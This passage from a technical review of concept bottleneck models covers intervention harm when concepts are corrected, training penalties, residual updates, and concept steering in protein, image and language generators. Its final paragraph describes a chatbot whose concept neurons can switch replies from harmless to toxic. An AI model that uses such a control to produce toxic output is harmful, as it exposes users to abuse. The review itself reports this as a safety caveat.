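Another test paired each bird species with a typical background during training and changed the backgrounds at test time. MixCEM was the most accurate model both before and after correction when the concepts were incomplete. With complete concepts, plain bottlenecks and ordinary hybrids were more accurate than MixCEM before correction.

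Much of the effectiveness of corrections in MixCEM seems to come from the loss on the fixed vectors. In tests on a quarter of the reduced CUB training data, giving this loss a small weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Changing the residual dropout rate, even to zero, made little difference in those tests, though dropout clearly helped on CelebA. MixCEM also remained correctable when trained without a concept loss, much like the network trained with L_int.

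Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note two cases where the remedy may fail. If noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert as well as the model, nobody can correct it, and its residual may still mislead the predictor. When concepts are missing, corrections don't always restore the accuracy the model had on clean images. Shrinking the residual removes useful information along with the misleading part.

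## When correcting some concepts makes the answer worse

L_int trains a hybrid to answer well when every named concept is correct. But if a user checks only three of 50 concepts, the task predictor receives a mixture of true and predicted concepts, and its answer can be worse than if the user had done nothing.

Earlier work had already found that corrections can increase error in models without a residual. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on SkinCon, a set of skin disease photographs. Corrections raised the average error of every bottleneck whose task predictor had been trained on predicted concepts, whichever concepts they corrected first. They also "corrected" CUB images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and the error rose to more than seven times its starting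 value. The cause was a common way of handling hidden body parts, in which the correction sets a wing's colours to absent if the wing is out of view. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts can increase a plain bottleneck's error, which they attribute to leaked information in the concept scores.

Verghese and colleagues asked whether hybrids that meet the two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localization, can still give worse answers when only some concepts are corrected. They also asked whether L_int prevents this in practice.

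### Harm at the end and harm on the way

Let S be the set of concepts that a user corrects. The task risk R_S is the average loss when the concepts in S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predicted values, and the residual stays the same. The intervention harm of S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_∅ is the risk with no corrections. A correction is harmful if η(S) is positive and safe otherwise. For a fixed S, this is the intervenability formula of Laguna and colleagues with the sign reversed. Verghese and colleagues speak of endpoint harm when S contains every named concept and of partial harm when it contains only some.

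A model can have partial harm without endpoint harm. Suppose a knee's grade is the number of places with a bone spur. The knee has one spur, on the inner side, but the model misses it and predicts one on the outer side instead. The two mistakes cancel out, so the count is still one and the grade is right. If a user marks the inner spur as present, the count rises to two and the grade becomes wrong. Marking the outer spur as absent then brings the count back to one. L_int does not penalize this partial harm, because it measures the loss only after both corrections.

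Because η(S) is an average over the data, a "safe" correction can still spoil many individual answers, provided that it improves others by more.

### A true correction that scrambles the residual

Verghese and colleagues build a small example to prove that the two conditions don't rule out harm. A named concept C and a hidden property U are independent fair coin flips, and the answer is Y = C + bU, where b is any number above 1. With b = 3, the possible answers are 0, 1, 3 and 4.

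The model's predicted concept Ĉ is wrong with probability p, say 0.1, whatever the values of C and U. The residual is a single bit,

Z = Ĉ ⊕ U,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The task predictor recovers U by computing Ĉ ⊕ Z, since the two copies of Ĉ cancel. Its answer is

f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + 3(Ĉ ⊕ Z).

Before any correction, the predictor always gets U right, and its answer is wrong only when Ĉ is wrong. When a user corrects Ĉ to C, the residual Z doesn't change, so it still depends on the old, wrong value. Combining Z with the true concept gives the opposite of U. The table shows the four cases in which the model mispredicts the concept.

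| C | U | Ĉ | Z | True answer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In 10% of the data, the answer is off by 1 before the correction and by 3 after it. The squared risk therefore rises from 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 to 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, so the harm is 0.8. In general, if the correction changes the size of the error from 1 to b in a fraction p of cases, the harm is (b² − 1)p. Accuracy stays at 90%, so an intervention curve that plots accuracy would be flat and would not show the harm.

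Localization holds exactly here. The true concept provides one bit about the answer, and Ĉ also provides one bit once Z is known. But Ĉ's bit can come entirely from decoding U, because the condition compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about.

The gap in sufficiency equals the uncertainty in whether the concept prediction is wrong, which is 0.47 bits out of 1 when p = 0.1 and about 0.01 bits when p = 0.001. By the theorem, the harm can be arbitrarily large however small the gap is, but this requires increasing the scale of the answers. To keep the harm at 0.8 with p = 0.001, b has to be about 28. Divided by the variance of the answer, (b² + 1)/4, the harm is always less than 4p, so it vanishes as the gap closes. The ratio of the two risks doesn't vanish, because the correction multiplies the squared risk by b² at any error rate.

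Another problem with the two conditions is that an ideal residual can miss them by the same total amount as the harmful one. Suppose Z is simpler and stores U directly. The predictor can then answer Ĉ + 3Z, and correcting the concept removes every error. Sufficiency now holds exactly, but localization falls short by 0.47 bits, because a score that is wrong 10% of the time carries only 0.53 bits about the concept.

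Espinosa Zarlenga had allowed for a hybrid that makes little use of its concepts. This example is worse, because the predictor does use the concept and is nearly the best possible one for the inputs it normally receives. However, the proof shows only that such a model can exist. It is not obvious why a network would learn the exclusive-or when storing U directly is simpler. L_int would also discourage it, because with squared error as the task loss, L_int can fall to zero if the residual stores U, but with the exclusive-or residual it cannot fall below 0.81 for any predictor.

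The harm also depends on the residual staying fixed, and Marcou and colleagues have designed one that changes with a correction.

### Penalising each harmful step

If no single correction ever raises the risk, no sequence of corrections can do harm. Verghese and colleagues turn this into a training penalty, the monotonic intervention loss:

L_mono = E[max(ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S, 0)].

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if the next correction lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. In the bone spur example, correcting either concept first raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 1. Correcting the other concept then adds no penalty. Since the formula takes the maximum for each example separately, a lower loss on one image can't offset a higher loss on another.

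Fifty concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, so training samples a few correction steps at a time. For each step, it picks how many concepts to correct first, with every number from none to all but one equally likely. It then shuffles the concepts, corrects that many from the start of the list, and tests the next one. The main experiments used five steps per batch, and sampling more brought little further improvement.

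L_mono measures how much the loss rises after a correction, so a network could also lower L_mono by doing worse before the correction, for example by changing its concept predictions. To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which treats the predicted concepts as constants in L_mono, so that this term trains only the residual and the task predictor.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) had already trained a concept embedding model on sequences of corrections in *Learning to Receive Help*. They penalised wrong answers before and after a sampled sequence, with a heavier penalty at the end of longer sequences. The model also learned to choose which concept to correct next. L_mono doesn't require a model to learn this choice, and it compares each step directly with the one before.

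L_mono penalizes corrections that make the answer worse but doesn't reward corrections that improve it. A predictor that ignores the named concepts therefore has an L_mono of zero, because corrections never change its answer. Verghese and colleagues combine L_mono with L_int to address this, but the combination still doesn't guarantee that corrections help, because both losses can reach zero when the residual alone gives the whole answer.

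### Every order of five corrections

The first experiment used artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones, all continuous. The input was 64 noisy mixtures of these concepts. The yes-or-no answer depended on a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. A setting called ω moved weight from the named concepts to the hidden ones. Each hybrid was entirely linear and had five residual units.

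Verghese and colleagues used only five named concepts, so they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in each of 10,500 models. Without either extra loss, L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders were harmful, and correcting all five concepts was also harmful on average. L_int made correcting all five helpful on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding L_mono reduced the largest harm from these partial corrections by up to 99.7%, although L_mono alone reduced the harm from correcting all five less than L_int did. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

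Giving the hidden concepts more weight increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the largest partial harm. The effect of incompleteness may come from the linear design, in which the concept scores and the residual are both linear functions of the same input. The residual can therefore compensate for almost any weight on a named concept, as in the post-hoc hybrids, so ordinary training does little to determine that weight.

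Suppose, for simplicity, that the answer is a number, that a concept's true weight is ψ, and that the predictor gives it a weight of w. If the errors in this concept are unrelated to the other errors in the answer, correcting it changes the squared risk in proportion to

(ψ − w)² − ψ².

The correction makes the answer worse if w has the opposite sign to ψ or is more than twice its size. As the hidden concepts gain weight, ψ shrinks, and so does the range of w in which correction is safe. L_int pushes w towards ψ, but correcting only some concepts can still do harm if errors in different concepts cancel out, as they did with the bone spurs.

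### Fifty concepts and 200 birds

The second experiment used CUB with its original photo-by-photo labels. Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available. To measure incompleteness, they trained a linear classifier on the true concepts in each set and divided its log loss by that of a classifier that used only how common each species was. The ratio ran from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best sets left much of the answer unexplained. Noisy labels would also raise this ratio, so it doesn't measure only missing concepts.

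For each set, they trained three hybrids on image features from a frozen CLIP network: one with neither extra loss, one with L_int, and one with both. Each hybrid had 32 residual units. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in the same 512 random orders.

| Measure | L_int alone | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm found, average over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
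| Accuracy before correction | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The hybrids trained with neither loss had an accuracy of 77.94%, a concept error of 0.1410 and an endpoint harm of 0.0198. Adding L_int lowered the endpoint harm to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly. Less complete concept sets were modestly associated with more harm of every kind.

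L_int raised the concept error by about 10%, and adding L_mono removed roughly two-thirds of that increase. Neither loss trains the concept predictor directly in this design, so the changes probably came through the ordinary task loss, which affects the concept scores more strongly when the task predictor gives them more weight.

The harms are very small. They are differences in average log loss, so a harm of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. The count of harmful orders ignores the size of the harm, because it includes any order in which the harm exceeds 0.00000001 at any of the 49 points before the last correction. If corrections barely change the average loss, tiny fluctuations will often push it above its starting value. The fall in harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% is therefore weaker evidence of an improvement than the 93% reduction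 in the largest harm. The count is also more lenient than L_mono in one respect. It compares each state with the start, so an order that first helps a lot and then loses half the gain counts as harmless.

The benefits of correcting concepts are just as small. With L_int alone, supplying all 50 true concepts has the same effect as raising the probability of the right species from 50% to 50.1%. L_int helped a large hybrid much more in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, but there it had five times the weight and the labels were set by majority vote. With the original labels, Zabounidis and colleagues' hybrids also gained little from true concepts. Correcting concepts may do almost no harm in Verghese and colleagues' CUB hybrids because those hybrids make little use of their concepts.

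Harm therefore needs to be measured alongside benefit. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), a study of how to audit concept corrections, includes baselines that rescale the change a correction makes to the task scores, with the scale fitted to keep harm within a budget. Scaling that change to zero would remove all the harm, but also any benefit of the correction.

### Which corrections people would make

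The random orders used in training and testing probably differ from the orders in which users would correct concepts. Shin and colleagues needed 43 random corrections to halve a plain bottleneck's error on CUB, but only 12 when they began with the concepts the model was least sure about. How much a harmful state matters depends on how often users would reach it, which may be more or less often than random orders do. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing L_mono with other ways of choosing concepts.

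Correcting concepts in random order also produces implausible combinations. If the model predicts red wings and the user changes "black wings" to yes, the bird is marked as having both until the user reaches "red wings". Koh and colleagues avoid this by correcting related concepts together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead trains a small network to update the remaining concepts after each correction. Some of the harm from correcting only some concepts on CUB may come from such combinations, and correcting them in groups would be an easy way to find out how much.

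All these simulations also assume that the user supplies the labelled value every time. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested corrections by experts and laypeople, which mostly did not improve task accuracy. When laypeople corrected an accurate model, its accuracy fell slightly at first and then sharply. When they corrected an inaccurate model, its accuracy stayed the same or improved.

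## A residual that is updated when a concept is corrected

In most hybrids, correcting a concept does not change the residual, which made the error larger in the exclusive-or example. Verghese and colleagues add that the task predictor may never have been trained on the resulting combination of corrected concept and old residual.

Marcou and colleagues' residual stochastic concept bottleneck model (Res-SCBM) also updates the residual when someone corrects a concept. It models the concepts and the residual with one joint probability distribution, so a corrected concept is evidence about the residual's value.

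### One correction, several concepts

The method builds on the stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, which has no residual. Like the autoregressive model, it lets one correction change other concepts. For example, correcting a yellow warbler's main colour to yellow also makes a yellow crown more likely.

SCBM gives each concept a logit, an unbounded score z that the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns into a probability. The logits follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The network predicts their means and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertainty about one concept relates to uncertainty about another. Like the model of Havasi and colleagues, SCBM then repeatedly draws a zero or one for each concept and averages the resulting predictions.

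Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset and a separate one for each image. On CUB, before any concepts were corrected, the single matrix gave 68.2% accuracy and the separate matrices gave 69.9%, about two points more than a plain hard bottleneck. Accuracy also rose faster with corrections than in the plain model, and the method avoids the slow sampling of the autoregressive design.

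On CIFAR-10, concept embedding models were slightly more accurate than SCBM, even though they predicted the concepts less well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspected that the embeddings leaked information the concepts lacked, and they suggested adding a side channel to the covariance matrix, as Res-SCBM does.

### How the residual moves

For each image, Res-SCBM predicts one Gaussian over the concept logits and the residual logits. The means are μ_c and μ_r. The covariance matrix has a block Σ_cc for the concepts, a block Σ_rr for the residual, and a block Σ_rc for the covariances between the two. When a user corrects every concept, the concept logits take new values z′_c, and the mean of the residual becomes

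μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z′_c − μ_c).

This is the standard formula for the mean of one part of a Gaussian when the other part is known. If the user corrects only some concepts, the same formula updates the residual and the remaining concepts together.

Take one concept and one residual unit. The concept's logit has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, the residual's logit has a mean of −0.5, and their covariance is 0.6. The user marks the concept as present, which sets its logit to 2. The residual's mean moves to

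−0.5 + (0.6 / 1) × (2 − (−1)) = 1.3.

The sigmoid of that mean rises from 0.38 to 0.79, so a unit that was probably off is now probably on.

These two numbers aren't quite the chances of drawing a 1, because the model draws the logit from a distribution around the mean. If the residual's variance is also 1, correcting the concept reduces it to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the chance of a 1 rises from about 0.40 to about 0.76.

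With several concepts, multiplying by Σ_cc⁻¹ prevents the same evidence from being counted twice. If two concepts nearly always occur together, correcting the second adds little information once the first is corrected. The task predictor, a single linear layer, then receives the true values of the corrected concepts and newly drawn zeros and ones for the residual.

An update like this could handle the exclusive-or example, in which the residual has to flip whenever the concept does. If the hidden property is absent, the residual equals the concept, so their covariance should be positive. If the property is present, the residual is the opposite of the concept, so the covariance should be negative. A separate covariance matrix for each image can represent both cases, but in a single matrix for the whole dataset they would cancel out.

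The update reflects correlation rather than causation. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, argue that corrections should instead spread from causes to effects along a causal graph, so that learning that a patient smokes makes lung cancer more likely. But when the model has misread an image, a correction to an effect should also update its causes, because learning that a patient has lung cancer makes it more likely that they smoke. A causal graph is better suited to predicting what would happen if someone changed the concept in the world. Chen and Zhao also assume that the concepts are sufficient for the task and that the graph is known, which rules out an unlabelled residual.

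### Neither independent nor a copy

Marcou and colleagues want the residual to depend on the concepts, but not too strongly. The reduced CUB set keeps breast colour and drops underparts colour, and the two often match. Suppose a residual unit has learned to detect yellow underparts, and the model misses the yellow on both parts of a bird. When a user corrects the breast colour, the unit should also move towards "yellow". A unit independent of breast colour wouldn't move, while one that copied breast colour would move but give the predictor no new information.

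Independence penalties have the opposite aim. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the residual should contain no information about the concepts, which in that paper are beliefs about the environment. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) still pursue this aim in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*. They report that reducing the mutual information between concepts and residual made models rely on their concepts again without losing accuracy.

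The disagreement comes largely from what happens to the residual after a correction. Any information the residual shares with the corrected concept goes out of date if the residual stays fixed, but that same information causes the residual to change if it is updated. In the earlier example of a concept and one copy with equal weights, correcting the concept left the score on the decision boundary. If the copy were updated to match the concept, the correction would flip the prediction.

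The two aims can be compatible, because the penalties measure dependence across the whole dataset, while Σ_rc describes a single image. The exclusive-or residual is independent of the predicted concept across the dataset, but the concept completely determines it within each image. Marcou and colleagues didn't compare Res-SCBM with a penalised residual, so it is unclear which approach makes corrections more effective.

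### Accuracy with missing concepts

The table shows accuracy before any corrections, averaged over three training runs. Unless stated otherwise, the residual has 20 units. "With L_int" means training also included the full-correction loss, which here uses the updated residual.

| Model | CUB | CUB, reduced | AwA2 | AwA2, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.60% | 64.77% | 92.93% | 92.50% |
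| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.91% | 100% | 76.20% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.63% | 47.87% | 92.30% | 68.20% |
| SCBM, no residual | 71.30% | 49.03% | 91.87% | 68.43% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.50% | 64.77% | 92.63% | 91.87% |
| Res-SCBM without L_int | 70.87% | 64.43% | 92.60% | 91.87% |
| Res-SCBM with L_int | 71.80% | 68.20% | 92.77% | 91.77% |

The residual adds 19 points to SCBM's accuracy on reduced CUB and 23 on reduced AwA2, but less than one point on either complete set. On reduced AwA2, Res-SCBM beats the classifier that receives the true concepts by more than 15 points, so it must be using information that the nine named concepts lack. The update happens only when someone corrects a concept, so these results are not evidence for it. Concept embeddings, which have no such update, do equally well on reduced AwA2.

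When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 concepts of reduced CUB, Res-SCBM's accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts reaches 84.9%, so the residual was still useful after the corrections. Res-SCBM was also more accurate than concept embeddings after the first few corrections. On the full AwA2 set, the concepts determine the animal, but Res-SCBM's accuracy stayed below 100% even with every concept corrected, so the residual must still have caused some wrong predictions.

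### Updates in the wrong direction

On both versions of AwA2, the first few corrections slightly lowered the concepts' average ROC-AUC, but it recovered with further corrections. SCBM showed a similar dip on the full set, so the residual is probably not the cause.

One possible cause is the rule for choosing the corrected logit. Marcou and colleagues use the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, which sets the logit of a concept marked "present" to the 95th percentile. Suppose the model correctly gives a concept a logit of 3, but the 95th percentile is 2. A user who confirms that the concept is present then lowers its logit by 1. With the variance and covariance from the earlier example, the residual's mean falls by 0.6, as if the user had cast doubt on the concept. On AwA2 the models already predict the concepts very well, so most random corrections only confirm correct predictions.

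Vandenhirtz and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2024 and proposed a rule that moves each logit only towards the user's answer and limits how far it can move. On CUB, this rule made corrections more effective than the percentile rule, but Marcou and colleagues kept the percentile rule.

### Twenty residual units or 500

Marcou and colleagues then trained Res-SCBM on reduced CUB with 20 and with 500 residual units, each with and without L_int.

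| Residual units | Without L_int | With L_int |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Corrections raise accuracy | Corrections raise accuracy more |
| 500 | Corrections leave accuracy almost unchanged | Corrections raise accuracy about as much as with 20 |

Adding corrections improved the concepts by similar amounts in all four models, but it changed the answer more in some models than in others.

The 500-unit model without L_int has a flat curve even though it updates its residual by the formula, so updating was evidently not enough to keep a large residual from dominating the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga made a hybrid with 500 free neurons correctable by adding L_int, even though that model never updates its residual.

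The update may still help, but Marcou and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates its effect. A simple test would correct a trained Res-SCBM's concepts while holding the residual at its old value. A fairer test would also train a second model with L_int and a fixed residual, since the first model's predictor was trained with updated residuals. Comparing the published results of the two 500-unit models wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the models differ in several other ways, including whether the concepts and the residual are hard or soft.

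The closest evidence comes from models without a residual. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the area under the intervention curve on the full CUB set, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. A plain bottleneck scored 0.955. Adding a covariance matrix to the frozen model raised this to 0.968, and training that matrix on corrections raised it to 0.970, so most of the gain came from spreading corrections to other concepts. The same may not hold for a residual. The network can learn which concepts occur together directly from their labels, but residual units have no labels, so it can learn their covariance with the concepts only through the answer.

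### Correlation across images and within one

A residual can match a concept across images and still not change when a user corrects the concept. Suppose both have a mean logit of 3 in one photograph and −3 in another. If the network predicts zero covariance between them within each photograph, changing the concept from −3 to 3 in the second photograph leaves the residual at −3, because the update formula uses only the covariance within that photograph.

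Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that this covariance may be weak, and suggest that later work find ways to strengthen it. Part of their training encourages a weaker link, because it penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, including those that link concepts to the residual, to avoid learning accidental dependencies. L_int is the only part of the loss that directly rewards a useful update of the residual. This could be why the 500-unit model without L_int hardly responded. Its residual may have copied the concepts through the means, and the update can't correct that copy.

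In plots for two images from reduced AwA2, the covariances between concepts and residual differed between residual units and between the images, so the network had learned some dependence between the two. The plots don't show how often the resulting updates to the residual change an answer.

### The cost of a shared matrix

The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables, which are the concepts and residual units together. For n variables, it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, and the network predicts all of them for every image. Reduced CUB with 20 residual units has 42 variables and 903 entries. With 500 units, it has 522 variables and 136,503 entries. If a linear layer predicts these from the 512 features of ResNet-18, the image network used for CUB, that layer has about 70 million weights, roughly six times as many as ResNet-18.

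The tests also don't show how often correcting only some concepts does harm, as it can in hybrids trained with L_int and a fixed residual. Updating the residual might reduce this harm by keeping the concepts and the residual consistent, but if the covariance is badly estimated, one correction could cause several new errors.

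## Unknown-concept channels in generative and language models

Most of the models discussed so far predict a class or a number, so a long enough list of concepts could make their residual unnecessary. No such list is realistic for a model that generates images, proteins or text. Papers on these generative models usually call the residual the "unknown" or "unsupervised" part.

### Why a generator needs a residual

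Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, argue that a fixed number of concepts can't represent everything a generative task needs. Their model, for example, learns by filling in masked amino acids in the chain that makes up a protein. Its concepts, such as electric charge, describe the whole chain, so they have the same values at every position. If the output layer received only the concepts, it would make the same prediction at every masked position. The unknown part provides information about the amino acids around each masked position, so the predictions can differ.

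In text, too, the known concepts leave much of the output unspecified. A sports label makes "coach" more likely throughout a news article but doesn't specify who won. Picking one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes up to 16.6 bits of information, while a choice among four news topics supplies at most two bits for the entire article.

Users correct a classifier by supplying a concept's true value so that it gives the right answer, whereas they steer a generator by requesting a value the output doesn't have yet, such as a lower charge. The output should change as requested and otherwise stay the same, but it can't always do both. For example, aromaticity is the share of three particular amino acids in the chain, so raising it means replacing others, which can also change the protein's weight and charge.

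### Known and unknown parts at right angles

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) brought hybrid bottlenecks to image generators, including diffusion models. A concept layer inside the generator splits its representation into a known part, trained on concept labels, and an unknown part. The later layers build the image from both. Training adds a concept loss and an orthogonality loss to the generator's usual loss.

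The protein model uses the same orthogonality loss. For each protein, it is the average over positions i of

|cos(z, h̃ᵢ)|,

where z is the known part and h̃ᵢ is the unknown part at that position. The loss is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Ismail and colleagues say it should stop the unknown part from being a mere transformation of the known part.

Making the known and unknown parts orthogonal doesn't guarantee that they carry different information. Suppose the known part is (a, b) and the unknown part is (−b, a). Their dot product is −ab + ab = 0, so the loss is zero for every input. But the unknown part contains the same two numbers, one with its sign flipped, and a linear output layer can use either copy. The loss can also penalise a harmless residual. If both vectors always have the same large constant in their first coordinate, their cosine is close to 1, even though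 the constant carries no information about the input.

The covariance and mutual-information penalties used on classifiers avoid both errors because they measure how two sets of values vary together across many examples. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their loss encourages separation but does not guarantee it, so some concept information can remain in the unknown part.

Later work adds concepts to pretrained image generators. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) inserts a small autoencoder partway through the generator, with separate scores for, say, "smiling" and "not smiling". It also describes the concept controller, a method for steering the same generators that needs less computation.

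### Steering proteins

The protein model of Ismail and colleagues has 718 named concepts. Software calculates 14 of them from the sequence, and the other 704 come from database annotations such as species and function. The network predicts a value for each concept and multiplies it by a learned vector of two numbers. A single linear layer then predicts each masked amino acid from these vectors and the unknown part.

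During training, the output layer receives the true concept values, which are calculated from the complete protein, while the network's input has a quarter of the amino acids masked. Suppose a chain of 100 amino acids has ten aromatic ones, and six of them are visible. The true aromaticity then shows that four of the 25 masked amino acids are aromatic, which can't be determined with certainty from the unknown part. Training should therefore encourage the output layer to use the concept, as in the hospital task of Havasi and colleagues.

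The researchers compared their model with two conditional models trained on the same data. Both receive the concept values as inputs alongside the sequence, and one (CC-pLM) also predicts the concepts. The next table gives perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each gap. LBSTER and ESM2 are ordinary protein models.

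| Model | Receives true concepts in the test | 24M parameters | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER | No | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | No | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| C-pLM | Yes | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CC-pLM | Yes | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

The bottleneck seems to reduce performance only a little. At 150 million parameters, the model with the bottleneck is slightly worse than LBSTER and clearly better than ESM2, and at 24 million it is much better than LBSTER.

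To test steering, the researchers tried to raise each of the 14 calculated concepts in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They masked 5% of each protein, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the masked parts. The concept bottleneck model moved the property in the right direction almost every time, more than 15% ahead of the conditional models, and its average change was three times as large as theirs. When the researchers steered hydropathy (how strongly a protein repels water) and then charge, both moved in the right direction in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

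Part of this advantage comes from choosing which amino acids to replace. The bottleneck and CC-pLM masked the ones that contributed most to the unwanted value, while C-pLM masked at random because it doesn't predict concepts. In a separate test on 50 proteins, choosing the positions doubled the bottleneck's effect. CC-pLM is therefore the fairer comparison. Training also gave both models the same pressure to use the true concepts, so that pressure can't explain why the bottleneck did better. The cause could be the short linear path from each concept to the output or the orthogonality loss, but the two models differ in both.

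Larger models had lower perplexity but were no easier to steer. This fits the design, since changing a concept shifts each amino acid's score by a fixed weight times the change in the concept. As in the post-hoc hybrids, the unknown part doesn't affect this shift but can still outweigh it. A model trained with badly scaled aromaticity values had almost zero weights for aromaticity, and steering aromaticity did nothing. Small weights are therefore a useful sign that steering a concept may fail, though large weights don't guarantee that it will work.

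Ismail and colleagues also measured side effects by steering one concept and recalculating all 14. The other properties tended to move as they do in natural proteins, especially those that correlate strongly with the steered one, whereas the conditional models showed a quite different pattern. Some side effects follow from how the properties are defined, as with aromaticity. Others may reflect only which properties tend to occur together in the training data, and a designer might want to avoid those.

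In a more practical test, the researchers redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody with a large water-repelling patch on its surface. Each model could make at most five edits to reduce hydropathy. The concept bottleneck came second to LaMBO-2, a model trained specifically to optimise that property, but its designs were among those that changed the antibody's other surface properties least. All these measurements are computer predictions, and the researchers did not test the new antibodies in a laboratory.

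### An adversary for text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) turned Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, into a hybrid bottleneck. One layer has a neuron for each named concept, and a parallel layer has unsupervised neurons. A linear output layer uses both to score every possible next token. The concepts are the classes of four text collections, each of which has between two and 14 classes.

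To keep the concepts out of the unsupervised layer, Sun and colleagues use an adversary, as Koh and colleagues had suggested in 2020. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unsupervised neurons, while those neurons train to make it fail. For a classifier that gives concept k a probability pₖ, the two losses are the averages over the training texts of

L_d = −log p_true and L_e = Σ pₖ log pₖ.

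The first loss trains the classifier to give the true concept a high probability. The second loss trains the unsupervised layer, and is lowest when the classifier gives every concept the same probability. With four news topics, the minimum is −log 4 ≈ −1.39, when each topic gets 25%. After training, the researchers discard the classifier.

Like a covariance penalty, this method can miss information that averages out within each concept. Suppose an unsupervised neuron is +1 for football, −1 for tennis and 0 for business, with football and tennis equally common. A linear classifier can't use it to tell sport from business, but the output layer can use it to favour football or tennis words. If a user switches the topic to business partway through a football report, the neuron still favours football words.

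Sun and colleagues measured steering by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then generating 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the requested class. They also trained the model without the adversary, and this comparison is the clearest test in these papers of what a separating loss adds.

| Texts | Concepts | Chance | Steering success, no adversary | Steering success, with adversary |
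|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The adversary improved steering on all four datasets. Without it, steering still succeeded two to three times as often as chance on news and encyclopaedia entries. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random, which is accurate only for the film reviews.

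The adversary barely changed how accurately the concept neurons recognised the class of a text. On the encyclopaedia entries, accuracy was 99.3% without it and 99.2% with it, while steering success rose from 21% to 76%. A model can evidently detect a concept very accurately and still make little use of it when generating text.

The researchers judged fluency by the perplexity that an ordinary Llama 3 model assigns to the generated text.

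| Texts | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Bottleneck, no adversary | Bottleneck, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Business reviews | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

The adversary roughly doubled perplexity on film reviews and added little elsewhere. On business reviews, the bottleneck model's perplexity was almost twice the ordinary model's even without the adversary, so most of that increase comes from the bottleneck. Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

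Their steering test is easy in some respects. Without a prompt, the unsupervised neurons start with no user text that could pull the output towards another topic, and the model has nothing to leave unchanged. The value of 100 is also a very strong intervention. Results vary between base models too. On news, steering succeeded 90% of the time with Llama 2 13B but 62% with Mistral 7B. The results table gives no steering score for the ordinary fine-tuned model, though the researchers could have prompted it for sports news.

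They also built a chatbot with four concept neurons, two to detect harmless and harmful requests and two to control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy and produced the selected type of reply 91% of the time. A user who can switch on the harmless reply can also switch on the toxic one, so the design's safety depends on who has access to the neurons.

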